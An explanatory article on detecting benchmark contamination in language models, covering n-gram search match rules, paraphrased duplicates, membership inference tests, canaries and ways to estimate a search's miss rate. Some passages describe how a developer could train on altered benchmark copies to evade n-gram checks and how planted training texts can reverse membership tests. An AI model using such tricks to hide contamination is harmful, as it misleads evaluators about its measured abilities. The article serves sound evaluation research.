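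The strictest filter left mostly text that anyone could continue, such as the ten times table, the alphabet, or the American states in order. A model can continue such text without having seen a copy of it. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model inventing a text that was neither a predictable pattern nor close to something in its training data.

The 40% is not the miss rate for a typical test question, because Liu and colleagues selected sequences that a model had already memorised, and models mostly memorise text that occurs many times. The openings of web pages also contain a lot of standard wording. A model would probably find it much harder to complete a deleted question that had appeared only once. For a famous exam question that hundreds of sites have copied with small changes, the 40% may be more accurate.

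The experiment shows that "not in the training data" has no definite meaning without a match rule. The Sixth Amendment sequence was present by any ordinary standard, but it counts as absent if a match requires all 50 tokens in a row. An evaluator who reports an empty search should therefore state the length of the runs, the share that counted as a match, and whether capital letters and punctuation had to agree. In the searches by Xu and colleagues, for instance, a single changed capital letter breaks a match.

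Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could exploit the rule on purpose. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including a blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. They replaced tokens at random in some copies and changed the case of letters in others.

Even a model with half a billion parameters completed the original text word for word after further training on copies in which each token had a 50% chance of being replaced. Training on copies with the case of letters switched usually worked too, but training on isolated chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed. A dishonest developer could train a model on altered copies of a benchmark and then truthfully report no matching word sequences.

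### Paraphrases and familiar vocabulary

Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues showed that paraphrases in the training data can also raise scores, even when nobody intended to cheat. An n-gram search would find few of these paraphrases.

An evaluator might instead try to measure the effect of memorisation by rewording the test. If a model had memorised the original wording, its score on the new version should fall. Gevers and colleagues did this for WinoGrande, in which a model has to choose which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. They paraphrased the sentences using five language models, checked the results by hand, and tested ten open models on both versions. Every model scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, for example, dropped from 78% to 70%.

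This is probably not memorisation, although it looks like it. Xu and colleagues found no dirty WinoGrande items in any of the four corpora in the table. Gevers and colleagues compared the benchmark with models' training data and concluded that memorisation had a minimal effect.

A change in the scoring may account for part of the drop. In the original version, the evaluator fills the gap with each option and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow. The paraphrases put the gap at the end of the sentence, so the evaluator compares the probabilities of the options themselves. The original sentences may also contain accidental clues that the paraphrases removed. A lower score on a paraphrased test is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless a search or some other method also finds signs of it.

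Training text can also help a model simply by using the same vocabulary as the test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measure this with the *unigram cross-entropy*:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, P(w) is the share of the corpus's words that are w, and the sum runs over all the words in the benchmark. A lower value means the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus. If each of them became twice as common, the value would fall by one bit.

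Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on different but equally large selections from the same corpus. Stricter selections had vocabulary closer to that of seven target benchmarks. In DCLM, average accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit closer, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear. Accuracy on four other benchmarks did not follow this trend.

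An n-gram search can't show that a test is unlike the training data in general, which is the broadest claim an evaluator might want to make. The cross-entropy gives some evidence about this, but only for a whole benchmark and only in comparison with other corpora. Because it ignores word order, it can't show whether the training data contained a particular question.

### Who can run the search

Anyone can use a web page or their own software to search the corpora that Xu and colleagues indexed. A separate public index, which Balepur and colleagues used, covers the training data for a version of OLMo 2. If a model's developer has published everything, including the fine-tuning data, an outsider can check almost as thoroughly as the developer can.

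An open corpus also lets evaluators see which kinds of near match to expect. *MIXTUREVITAE* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a public corpus of 211 billion tokens whose listed sources include GSM8K's training questions and several large collections of synthetic mathematics problems. An exact search for a GSM8K test question might well find nothing, even though the corpus contains many similar questions.

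Nguyen and colleagues also chose to leave near duplicates from different sources in the corpus. They wanted to keep a variety of styles, and other developers had found that removing near duplicates too aggressively made models worse. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep the kind of text that let Liu and colleagues' models complete deleted sequences.

Only the developer of a closed model can search its training text, so outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to report. Gevers and colleagues note that, for GPT-4, OpenAI reported contamination in about 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 WinoGrande items. A reader can't check that figure or find out which nine or so items it refers to.

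More recent reports describe the data only in general terms. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. An evaluator can infer from this that no public record can cover all the training data.

According to an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic filtered test material, including images, out of the training data but accepted that some would get through. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had Claude compare each of the model's fixes with the official one and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it, discounting any similarity that a competent programmer would have produced anyway. This method infers memorisation from the model's output instead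 of searching the training data for the item.

Two laws require developers to disclose more about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the official template covers the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. California's AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data.

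Neither law gives an outsider a way to check whether a single test item is in the training data. The developer may have filtered out thousands of pages from a domain on the European list, and may have included a page from a smaller site whose domain isn't on the list. If a summary names a public dataset, though, the evaluator can search that dataset, and a match makes it much more likely that the model saw the item. The evaluator can also check a model's stated cutoff date against the collection period in a Californian summary.

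A developer could search its training data on behalf of outside evaluators without publishing the data. The evaluators would have to trust the results. They would also have to reveal the test items to the developer, so the safest time to ask is after the model has taken the test.

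## Inferring from the model whether it saw an item

An evaluator who can search neither the training text nor a good record of the domain can still test the model itself for signs that it saw an item. Researchers developed these tests, called membership inference, mainly to show that something *was* in the training data, for example in a privacy audit or a copyright claim. They work much less well for showing that a test item is new.

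### From low loss to the likelihood ratio

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on a text is the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the simplest test flags an item as a *member* (something in the training data) if the model's loss on it is below a threshold.

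This test can give the wrong answer because some texts are easier to predict than others. A model can have a low loss on a plain sentence it never saw and a high loss on a page of unusual notation it did see.

A test's *true positive rate* is the share of members it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces both. The *AUC*, a common summary over all thresholds, is the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

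Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed that such averages can mislead. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and applied the loss test to those and 25,000 others. The test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, while among the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The test was therefore very good at showing that a few pictures were absent from the training data, but useless for proving that any were present.

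This is unlikely to carry over to language models. The classifier got nearly all its training pictures right, so a picture it badly misjudged was almost certainly new. A language model still predicts much of its training text poorly, so a high loss is only weak evidence that a text is new.

To allow for difficulty, Carlini and colleagues developed the *likelihood-ratio attack*. The tester trains many models on random selections of data, some with the item and some without, and records the loss of each on the item. The tester then fits one bell curve to the losses of the first group and another to those of the second, and compares their heights at the loss of the model under test:

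ratio = (height of the "with" curve) / (height of the "without" curve)

Suppose the losses average 2.0 with the item and 2.2 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.05 gives a ratio of about 2.7, which is mild evidence of membership. A loss of 2.2 gives about 0.14, which is fairly good evidence of absence. So the method can provide evidence of either membership or absence, provided the curves are far enough apart.

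Membership inference attacks on language models usually aren't reliable. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters to run such an attack properly. When each model saw its data once, with the usual amount of data for its size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Training one model on the same data ten times raised the AUC to 0.797.

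*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the items the attack flags with the highest confidence change from run to run, although its overall ranking remains informative.

### What a single exposure leaves behind

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report one of the strongest recent results in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used the open model OLMo 2, whose developer has also published the order of the training data and several complete training runs. They paired documents by source, length and predictability, and chose one at random from each of 7,814 pairs. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining with the chosen documents swapped in. The developer's original run provided the same model trained without those documents.

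The main analysis covers 4,832 documents that the new model saw once. On average, a single exposure made each token of a document about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure does leave a trace in the model.

The effect of a paper's own insertion is also small compared with other changes. Papers from arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and other fields, gained nearly twice as much from the model's training on *other* arXiv papers as from their own insertion. A test item could therefore look familiar because the model had read a lot of similar material, even if the item itself was not in its training data.

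Comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of members. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each source raised it to 31.4%. Short, formulaic posts from question-and-answer sites were much easier to detect than long papers.

### Why a negative result says little

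A tester who accuses a developer wants few false alarms, so researchers tune their tests to flag rarely and correctly. Such a test also misses most members. Suppose it flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members. Given 500 of each, it leaves 475 members and 495 non-members unflagged, so a negative result lowers the probability of membership only from 50% to 49%.

The table shows the same calculation for the results of Banaei and colleagues, always with a prior of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%.

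| Test | Members detected | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Best test without a second model | at most 1.6% | 49.8% |
| Comparison with the model trained without the documents | 3.8% | 49.3% |
| The same, allowing for noise | 8.8% | 47.9% |
| The same, with a threshold for each source | 31.4% | 40.9% |
| Plain comparison, arXiv papers seen four times | 41% | 37.3% |
| Plain comparison, arXiv papers seen eight times | 79% | 17.5% |

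The first row is closest to an outsider's position, and there a negative result is almost no evidence that the model didn't see the item. The last row is more encouraging, though it rests on only about 100 pairs. A much-copied benchmark question may leave a trace that a good test would find. But if the prior probability that the model saw the item is 90%, a negative result lowers it only to 86%, even in the fourth row.

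An evaluator could instead clear an item only if it looks less like a member than 99% of known members do. If the scores of members and non-members followed two bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.767 would clear about 10% of non-members, and a cleared item's probability of being a member would fall from 50% to about 9%. So a membership test could in principle give useful evidence that an item was absent from the training data, but only for a minority of items.

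That figure is probably optimistic. Under the same assumption, the usual threshold would catch about 10% of members, but it caught 3.8%. The evaluator would also need known members of the same kind to set the threshold, and a second model trained in nearly the same way. Banaei and colleagues got almost the same AUC (0.745) with a second model trained on the original data in a different order, but nobody outside the company can train such a model for a closed commercial one. Using an earlier published checkpoint of OLMo 2 instead gave an AUC of only 0.603.

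Traces of a document also fade as training continues. Documents from about the first sixth of the training run kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. The later training that turns a model into an assistant weakened the traces less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

### Tests that need only the model's text

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) test such models by giving them the first half of a text and sampling 50 or 100 continuations. For each continuation, they measure *coverage*, the share of the real second half made up of word sequences of at least a set length that also appear in the continuation. They then combine the scores, for instance by taking the highest.

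In the baker example, the model gets the question's first nine words, "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each", and continues "and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?", where the original has 70. If only matching runs of at least three words count, the last six of the nine remaining words are covered, or 67%. A model that had never seen the question could easily write this. Hallinan and colleagues favour the highest score because they expect few accurate continuations of unseen text, but that expectation is safer for novels than for formulaic test questions.

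A low score is also inconclusive. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. For a 90% chance of reproducing even the easiest of those 713, the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts. A model can retain a statistical trace of a text without being able to reproduce it, and it might retain an answer without the wording of the question.

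Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, tried such tests on deliberate leaks. They chose 600 questions that a model got wrong, trained it on 300 of them, and checked whether the tests could tell the two halves apart. Their best method asks the model to write out the answer options. Its F1 score ranged from 82% to 88% on MMLU and from 96% to 100% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation. (Flagging all 600 questions would score 67%.)

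Another method checks whether the model assigns the original order of the answer options a higher probability than any other order. Four options have 24 possible orders, so an unseen question should be flagged about one time in 24 if the model has no general preference among orders. Like the first method, this one tests a single item. A third method keeps only the last seven words of the question and checks whether the model still answers correctly. It often did worse than flagging every item.

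These scores come from models that had just been trained on the leaked questions ten times. Based on negative results, Hidayat and colleagues then published subsets of both benchmarks that they describe as verified to be free of contamination for several popular models. That description is too strong, because the experiment shows that the method finds most questions a model was recently and repeatedly trained on, but doesn't give a miss rate for a question the model was trained on once, months earlier, from a web page.

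### Benchmarks that dates gave away

Some membership tests have looked much better than they are because of how researchers chose the examples. WikiMIA, a widely used collection, takes its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after 2023. A reader can tell that a page about a referendum in February 2023 is one of the newer ones without using the model. Banaei and colleagues recount that Das and colleagues beat the best reported attacks on several such collections with simple classifiers that had no access to the model.

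Hallinan and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their method reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 on a newer collection split by date, but only 0.57 on a harder one they built from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The second figure may be too low, since a model that had learned the old version of an article would also do well at continuing passages that the new version kept. Even so, the AUC of 0.84 is no guide to how the method would do on two equally old test questions.

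Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality. A classifier that used only the words of each text then did no better than guessing. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of the attacks that tied for best was among the simplest. It compares the model's loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

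Curated mathematics questions such as those in GSM8K were much easier to detect than other data. But when Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. Even the 0.68 may partly reflect the choice of texts, because Shi and colleagues did not match them by difficulty. When Banaei and colleagues did so, no test without a second model exceeded 0.57.

### The model that nobody can train

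Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better examples aren't enough. To show that a positive result is evidence that the model saw an item, the tester has to know how often the test would flag that particular item if the developer had trained the same model without it. For a commercial model, the tester would need the secret data, the secret training method and the money to train the model again, probably many times.

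The usual substitute is to run the test on other items that the model can't have seen. Newer items, such as those WikiMIA uses, differ from older ones in date and subject. Items from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source years earlier, so that neither group was in the training data. A model may also happen to behave oddly on one item and normally on all the others.

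Another proposal compares how well a model predicts a published text with how well it predicts drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could equally well have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on her books would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because the books' publication led to many other web pages about Harry Potter.

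This objection is serious in a copyright case but less so in an evaluation. If a published test question led to forum threads that discuss its solution, and the model was trained on those threads, the evaluator would want to know even if the question itself was not in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One is a *canary*, a random string that the author hides in a document before publishing it. Suppose a benchmark's author draws a nine-digit number at random and puts it in the file. A tester later ranks the model's loss on that number among its losses on 999 others drawn in the same way. If the model never saw the number, nothing distinguishes it from the rest, so

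false positive rate ≤ *k* / (number of candidates)

where *k* is the lowest rank that counts as a positive. Counting the ten lowest losses out of 1,000 as positive gives a bound of 1%, and the tester needs to know nothing about how the developer trained the model.

Another is a *watermark*, a slight, secret bias in the choice of words that carries over into a model trained on the text. The last is getting the model to reproduce a long and unpredictable passage, which it would almost never do by chance. (Near duplicates in the training data can also make this happen, but they count as contamination too.)

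Canaries, watermarks and extraction can prove that a model saw an item, but they help little in proving that it didn't. A developer can strip out a canary and keep the questions, or pick up the questions from a page that never had it. Zhang and colleagues cite watermarks that testers can detect when as little as 5% of the training text carries them, but one benchmark makes up a far smaller share. Failure to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the model never saw it, for the reason Hayes and colleagues found.

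Proving absence requires a bound on the miss rate, and therefore a model trained in the same way *with* the item. That model is as unobtainable as one trained without it. Choosing a canary at random can substitute for the model trained without the item when bounding false positives. It can't substitute for the model trained with the item when bounding misses, because they depend on how strongly training imprints an item, which random choice doesn't measure.

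### Testing a whole benchmark at once

Weak evidence about single items adds up over many. In *Proving test set contamination in black-box language models* (2024), Oren and colleagues proposed a test that uses the order of the questions in a benchmark file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to give it the highest probability than any other order. For example, if the tester compares the original order with 99 random shuffles, the original has a one in 100 chance of ranking as the most probable, unless the model learned the file.

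This gives the same sort of guarantee as a canary, but it applies to the test set as a whole, so it can't identify which questions the model saw. A negative result doesn't show that the set is new to the model, because a developer may have shuffled the questions, or the training data may have contained them one at a time on different pages.

*Dataset inference* also tests a whole set. It combines several membership scores and compares their average for the suspect items with the average for similar items the model can't have seen. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With only the earlier checkpoint for comparison, 87 pairs were needed.

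Here a negative result is some evidence against training. With 13 pairs, it would lower a 50% prior probability of training to about 17%. By the same calculation, a test with 30 pairs would detect training about 99% of the time, and a negative result would lower the same prior to roughly 1%.

This applies to the claim that the model trained on the *whole* set. If it saw only a tenth of the items, the average effect would be about a tenth as large, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take around 1,200 pairs. So a benchmark can get a convincing negative result even if the model saw dozens of its questions, and that result doesn't show that any particular question is new to the model.

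The comparison items must also be similar in kind to the test items. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with posts from question-and-answer sites, the test falsely identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A benchmark's author could avoid this mismatch by writing twice as many questions as needed, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. The evaluator would still need a reference model close to the one under test, and access to its probabilities.

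Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, take a middle course and pick out individual members from a set while limiting the share of mistakes among them. They give each candidate a p-value by comparing it with *n* known non-members:

*p* = (1 + number of non-members that look at least as much like members) / (*n* + 1)

They scale these values down by the estimated share of non-members among the candidates, sort them, and flag as many of the lowest as the chosen error limit allows. With a limit of 10%, non-members should make up no more than about 10% of the flagged items on average, provided the known non-members resemble the unknown ones.

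The guarantee covers the flagged group as a whole, but not the unflagged items. In one set of WikiMIA results with a 10% limit, the method found only about 2% to 6% of the members and left the rest unflagged. The dates may have made even those few easier to find. An evaluator can use this method to remove some contaminated questions from a benchmark, but can't conclude that the remaining questions are clean.

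### Tests that other people can fool

Someone could also deliberately arrange the training data to mislead the test. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, did this when fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In one version, a text counted as a member if any training text shared a run of seven tokens with it. To disguise members, they replaced the matching training texts with ones that still shared such a run but had little effect on the score. To make non-members look like members, they added training texts that shared no such run with them but affected the model almost as real copies would.

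The attack lowered the AUC of the best single-item test from 0.647 to 0.089, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the test now mostly gave the opposite of the right answer. The attack also reversed the results of dataset inference, which tests a whole set of items at once. The p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.999 for a set of members, and fell from 0.952 to below 0.001 for a set of non-members.

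Mangaokar and colleagues did not try it on pretraining, but anyone who can edit web pages that a developer is likely to collect, not just the developer, could sabotage the test by planting such texts.

For an evaluator, though, some of these errors come from the match rule rather than the test. A training text that shares only a seven-token run with a question gives the model little help, while a text that shares no such run but acts like a copy may give it the answer. The seven-token rule counts the test as wrong if it labels the question unseen in the first case or seen in the second, but in the second case the test may have correctly detected a near match that an n-gram search would miss.

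## How much confidence each method gives

So far, the coverage and recall in the miss-rate formula have mostly been guesses, but an evaluator can easily measure recall and can use a second record to roughly estimate coverage.

### Testing recall on known entries

To test recall, the evaluator draws entries at random from the record, alters each one in ways that a leaked copy might differ from a test item, and searches for the altered version. For example, the evaluator might swap the colours in a chess position or rename the variables in a program.

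Suppose the search finds all 300 altered entries. Its recall could still be below 1, because a search that misses one entry in 1,000 would pass this test about three times in four. Let *x* be the share of such entries that the search misses. The probability that it finds all *n* of them is (1 − x)ⁿ, and the evaluator wants the *x* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − x) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *x* is small, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so

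x ≈ 3/n

If a search finds all 300 test entries, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of entries, which means its recall is at least 0.99. A search with a higher miss rate would miss at least one of the 300 at least 95% of the time. This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. If the search misses one of the 300 entries, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%.

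The result holds only for the alterations that the evaluator tried. If 100 of the entries were mirrored, 100 renumbered and 100 reworded, the limit for each kind is 3%. And a search that finds every exact copy can still be almost blind to paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on real semantic duplicates from the training data of the open model Olmo 3. The best was the 50-character match that OpenAI used for GPT-4. It caught 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 0.3% of the duplicates of MBPP exercises. That filter should find 300 out of 300 exact copies of long questions, but only about 20 out of 300 duplicates like the Codeforces ones. (An item with many duplicates has a better chance, since the filter needs to catch only one.)

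The 1% is a limit, so it is more pessimistic than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when used in further calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when several are combined. One alternative is to start with a prior for *x*, update it on the results, and use the average. If every value of *x* was equally likely beforehand, the average after 300 successes is 1/302, or 0.33%. With a coverage of 0.9, using this average instead of the limit lowers the miss rate only from 10.9% to 10.3%, because most of the misses come from gaps in the record.

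### Estimating coverage from two records

Suppose two groups independently collect chess puzzles. One record holds 900, the other holds 800, and 720 are in both. The first record therefore has 90% of the puzzles in the second. If the second is a fair sample of all puzzles, the first has 90% of those too, and the total is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. In general,

total ≈ (size of first × size of second) / number shared

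Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They mark some, release them and see how many they catch again. The two records together hold 980 of the estimated 1,000 puzzles, so searching both raises coverage from 0.9 to 0.98. This helps far more than perfecting the search of either one.

Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, collected the papers that Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search each listed as citing 150 chosen papers, and measured the overlap. They estimated that the web held at least 114 million scholarly documents in English and that Google Scholar had about 87% of them.

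That 87% is probably too high. A paper that one search engine has found is more likely than average to be in the other, which is why Khabsa and Giles call their total a lower bound. In the puzzle example, suppose there are really 1,200 puzzles. Two independent records, of 900 and 800 puzzles, would share about 600, but if both groups collected from the same popular websites, they might share 720. The evaluator would then estimate that the record of 900 covers 90% of the puzzles, when it covers 75%.

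Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* compares official notifications with laboratory lists, and notes that doctors are more likely to notify severe or chronic cases. If those cases also reach the laboratory more often, reporting looks more complete than it is. Famous mathematical problems are like severe cases because everyone who compiles a list includes them, while a remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper may be on no list.

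Coverage can also look too low. This happens when the records share too few items because each tends to include what the other leaves out, or when the evaluator's match rule fails to recognise items they share. The evaluator can't tell from two records alone whether coverage looks too high or too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason.

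A database's coverage also doesn't show whether a search will find an item. In *The comparative recall of Google Scholar versus PubMed in identical searches*, Bramer and colleagues looked for 541 studies that earlier medical reviews had included. Google Scholar held 98% of them, but the reviewers' searches found 72% of the 541 in the 1,000 results it displays. PubMed, a medical database, held 91%, and the same searches found 68%.

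More fundamentally, comparing two public records can only measure coverage of public puzzles. Suppose a developer trained a model on all 1,000 public puzzles and on 250 more that its own software composed. The first record covers 900 of those 1,250, or 72%, but the comparison could not reveal the extra 250 because neither record could contain them. If the developer instead used only popular public puzzles, coverage might be above 90%. An estimate from two records is therefore a reasonable starting point for a model trained on public data, but a poor guide for one trained largely on private or synthetic data.

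### A worked certificate

An evaluator has 608 candidate test items and thinks that a fifth of them, about 122, were in the training data. With a coverage of 0.9 and a recall of 0.99, the miss rate is 1 − (0.9 × 0.99), or 0.109. The search should find matches for about 108 of the 122 and miss 13. After discarding the matches, the evaluator has 500 items left. The probability that any one of them was in training is

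(0.2 × 0.109) / (0.2 × 0.109 + 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

The model answers 300 of the 500 items correctly, a score of 60%. If all 13 contaminated items are among those correct answers, removing them lowers the score to 287 out of 487, or 58.9%. That drop of 1.1 percentage points is too small to matter for most purposes.

Contamination matters much more when scores are low. If the model had answered only 25 of the 500 correctly (5%), removing the 13 would leave 12 out of 487 (2.5%), so contamination could account for half the score. A very hard test therefore needs a much better search than an easy one.

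The 13 is an expected number, so the true number may be higher. Even if the prior, coverage and recall are correct and the items are independent, the number of contaminated items will vary between about 7 and 20 in 95% of such tests. If 20 were contaminated, the score on the rest would be 58.3%. An error in the prior can have a larger effect. If half the candidates had been in training, about 49 of every 500 items that passed the search would be contaminated, and the score on the rest could be as low as 55.7%.

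The matches themselves are a check on the prior. If there are few false matches,

expected misses = matches found × m / (1 − m)

With 108 matches, the expected number of misses is 13, without using any prior. If the search had found only 30 matches, the expected number of misses would be about 4. That would suggest that either the evaluator's prior of 20% was too high or the search was unable to detect a large group of items.

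### When the misses come together

A coverage of 0.9 can mean that the record has 90% of the items from every source, or that it has everything from nine equally large sources and nothing from a tenth. Test items often come from a single source, whose coverage may differ from this average.

Suppose the evaluator took all 500 items from one source. If that source is among the nine, the miss rate is only 1% and about one contaminated item remains. If it is the tenth, the search could not have found anything, and each item still has a 20% probability of being contaminated. About 100 of the 500 would then be contaminated, and the model's score on the rest could be as low as 50%. The estimate on the certificate would be 13 contaminated items in both cases.

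In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers left one pool of data out of their original check because they assumed that they were using it only for testing. The logic questions and some of the training data came from that pool. A later check found that 175 of the 450 logic questions (38.9%) shared a run of 13 words or tokens with the training data, while the mathematics and common-sense questions had no matches. Removing the contaminated questions changed each model's score by between 0.7 and 22.2 percentage points.

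Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar cluster in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets, which contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data to remove test items, and they have since corrected the error. An evaluator can look for such clusters by testing recall separately for each source of test items and asking where each source got its material.

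### The methods compared

The table gives the best claim that each method can normally support when it finds nothing.

| What the evaluator searches or tests | Claim that an empty result supports | Main source of misses | Has anyone measured the miss rate? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game databases | The exact position is absent | Puzzles, analysis and engine games outside the record | Only between collections of games | Anyone |
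| Structure databases | No near match, by the chosen similarity score | Synthetic and private structures, and strict match rules for crystals | No, though some causes of error are known | Anyone |
| Public code archives | The exact code is absent | Rewritten code and private repositories | Yes, for some tools and public training sets | Anyone, but searching file contents takes large downloads |
| Mathematical literature | The answer is absent | Different wording, obscure remarks and unpublished work | Only a minimum, from solutions found later | Specialists, with AI help |
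| Patent record | No single document disclosed the invention before the filing date | Synonyms, foreign languages and disclosures outside patents | Partly, from audits of examiners' searches | Professional searchers |
| The training text itself | The exact wording is absent | Paraphrases and translations | Yes, for known duplicates in open data | Anyone for open data, otherwise the developer |
| The model's behaviour | For a whole test, that the model did not train on all of it | Weak or faded traces | Yes for open models, no for closed ones | Anyone for some tests, but the best need a second model |

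Of the records, the structure databases give the strongest evidence, if the developer trained only on public structures and stated the cutoff date. They are also the only record in the table whose usual search looks for near matches. The model's behaviour gives the weakest evidence about single items.

None of these results supports the broadest claim, that an item is unlike the training data in general. Placing chess pieces at random can support it. For boards with many pieces, the bound on generated positions also gives a lower miss probability than any search in the table.

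### Where a second method helps

Two methods that each miss 10% of contaminated items will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same items.

Methods that compare wording tend to miss the same duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran five filters on the Codeforces duplicates, which together caught 10.9%. If the filters had worked independently, they would have caught about 18%. Tolerating changed words helps somewhat. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that accepts substituted, inserted or deleted words, and lists 36 test items that only this kind of search flagged. Manual checks confirmed that some of the matches were contamination but found that others were false.

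Comparing meanings catches more matches, but it also misses some. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to judge whether pairs of similar items were duplicates. The model wrongly rejected 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs that people had labelled as subsets, meaning roughly that one task is part of the other. It could also judge only the pairs that an earlier similarity search had selected.

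Checking dates and searching records work well together, because a search can find older copies of an item that looks new from its date. Both methods are likely to miss reworded or private material.

Testing the model's behaviour should help with private material, because private data affects a model as much as public data does. But many of these tests also depend on wording. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examines tests that ask a model to complete a question. An earlier study had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each problem. Anand gave the same test to a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it completed only 2.6%.

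The fine-tuned model may have kept what it learned from those problems while losing the ability to recite them. Anand considers the result consistent with missed contamination but not proof of it. Paraphrased training data could defeat such a test much as it defeats an n-gram search, so an evaluator who ran both and found nothing would have less assurance than two separate checks seem to offer.

A positive result on the completion test is also weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. When Anand supplied the first 80% of each problem, the seven models completed 6.2% of the AIME 2026 problems exactly, although every model was released before the competition took place. Many of those problems end in a short, predictable request such as "Find m+n". Comparing unrelated models from different developers reduces these false alarms, because an ending that they can all complete is probably just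 predictable. The comparison doesn't help to find contamination that the test misses.

### What a novelty statement should report

A reader can judge a claim of novelty only if the evaluator reports what the search could have found. A useful statement gives:

- the record and its version, since records grow and their search tools can fall behind;
- the date of the search;
- the match rule, including how it treats altered copies;
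- the nearest match found, even if it fails the rule;
- the tested recall, with the number of known entries, the alterations and the misses;
- the known gaps in coverage, including private and synthetic data;
- the model's cutoff date, and whether it covers fine-tuning.

The statement should count test items, because a count of training documents can sound far more reassuring. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that benchmark matches affected at most 0.026% of the documents in any of the developer's datasets. In a dataset of a million documents, that would be up to 260 documents, enough for a separate copy of every HumanEval exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that semantic duplicates make up about 4 in 10,000 items in Olmo 3's training data, yet they found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise.

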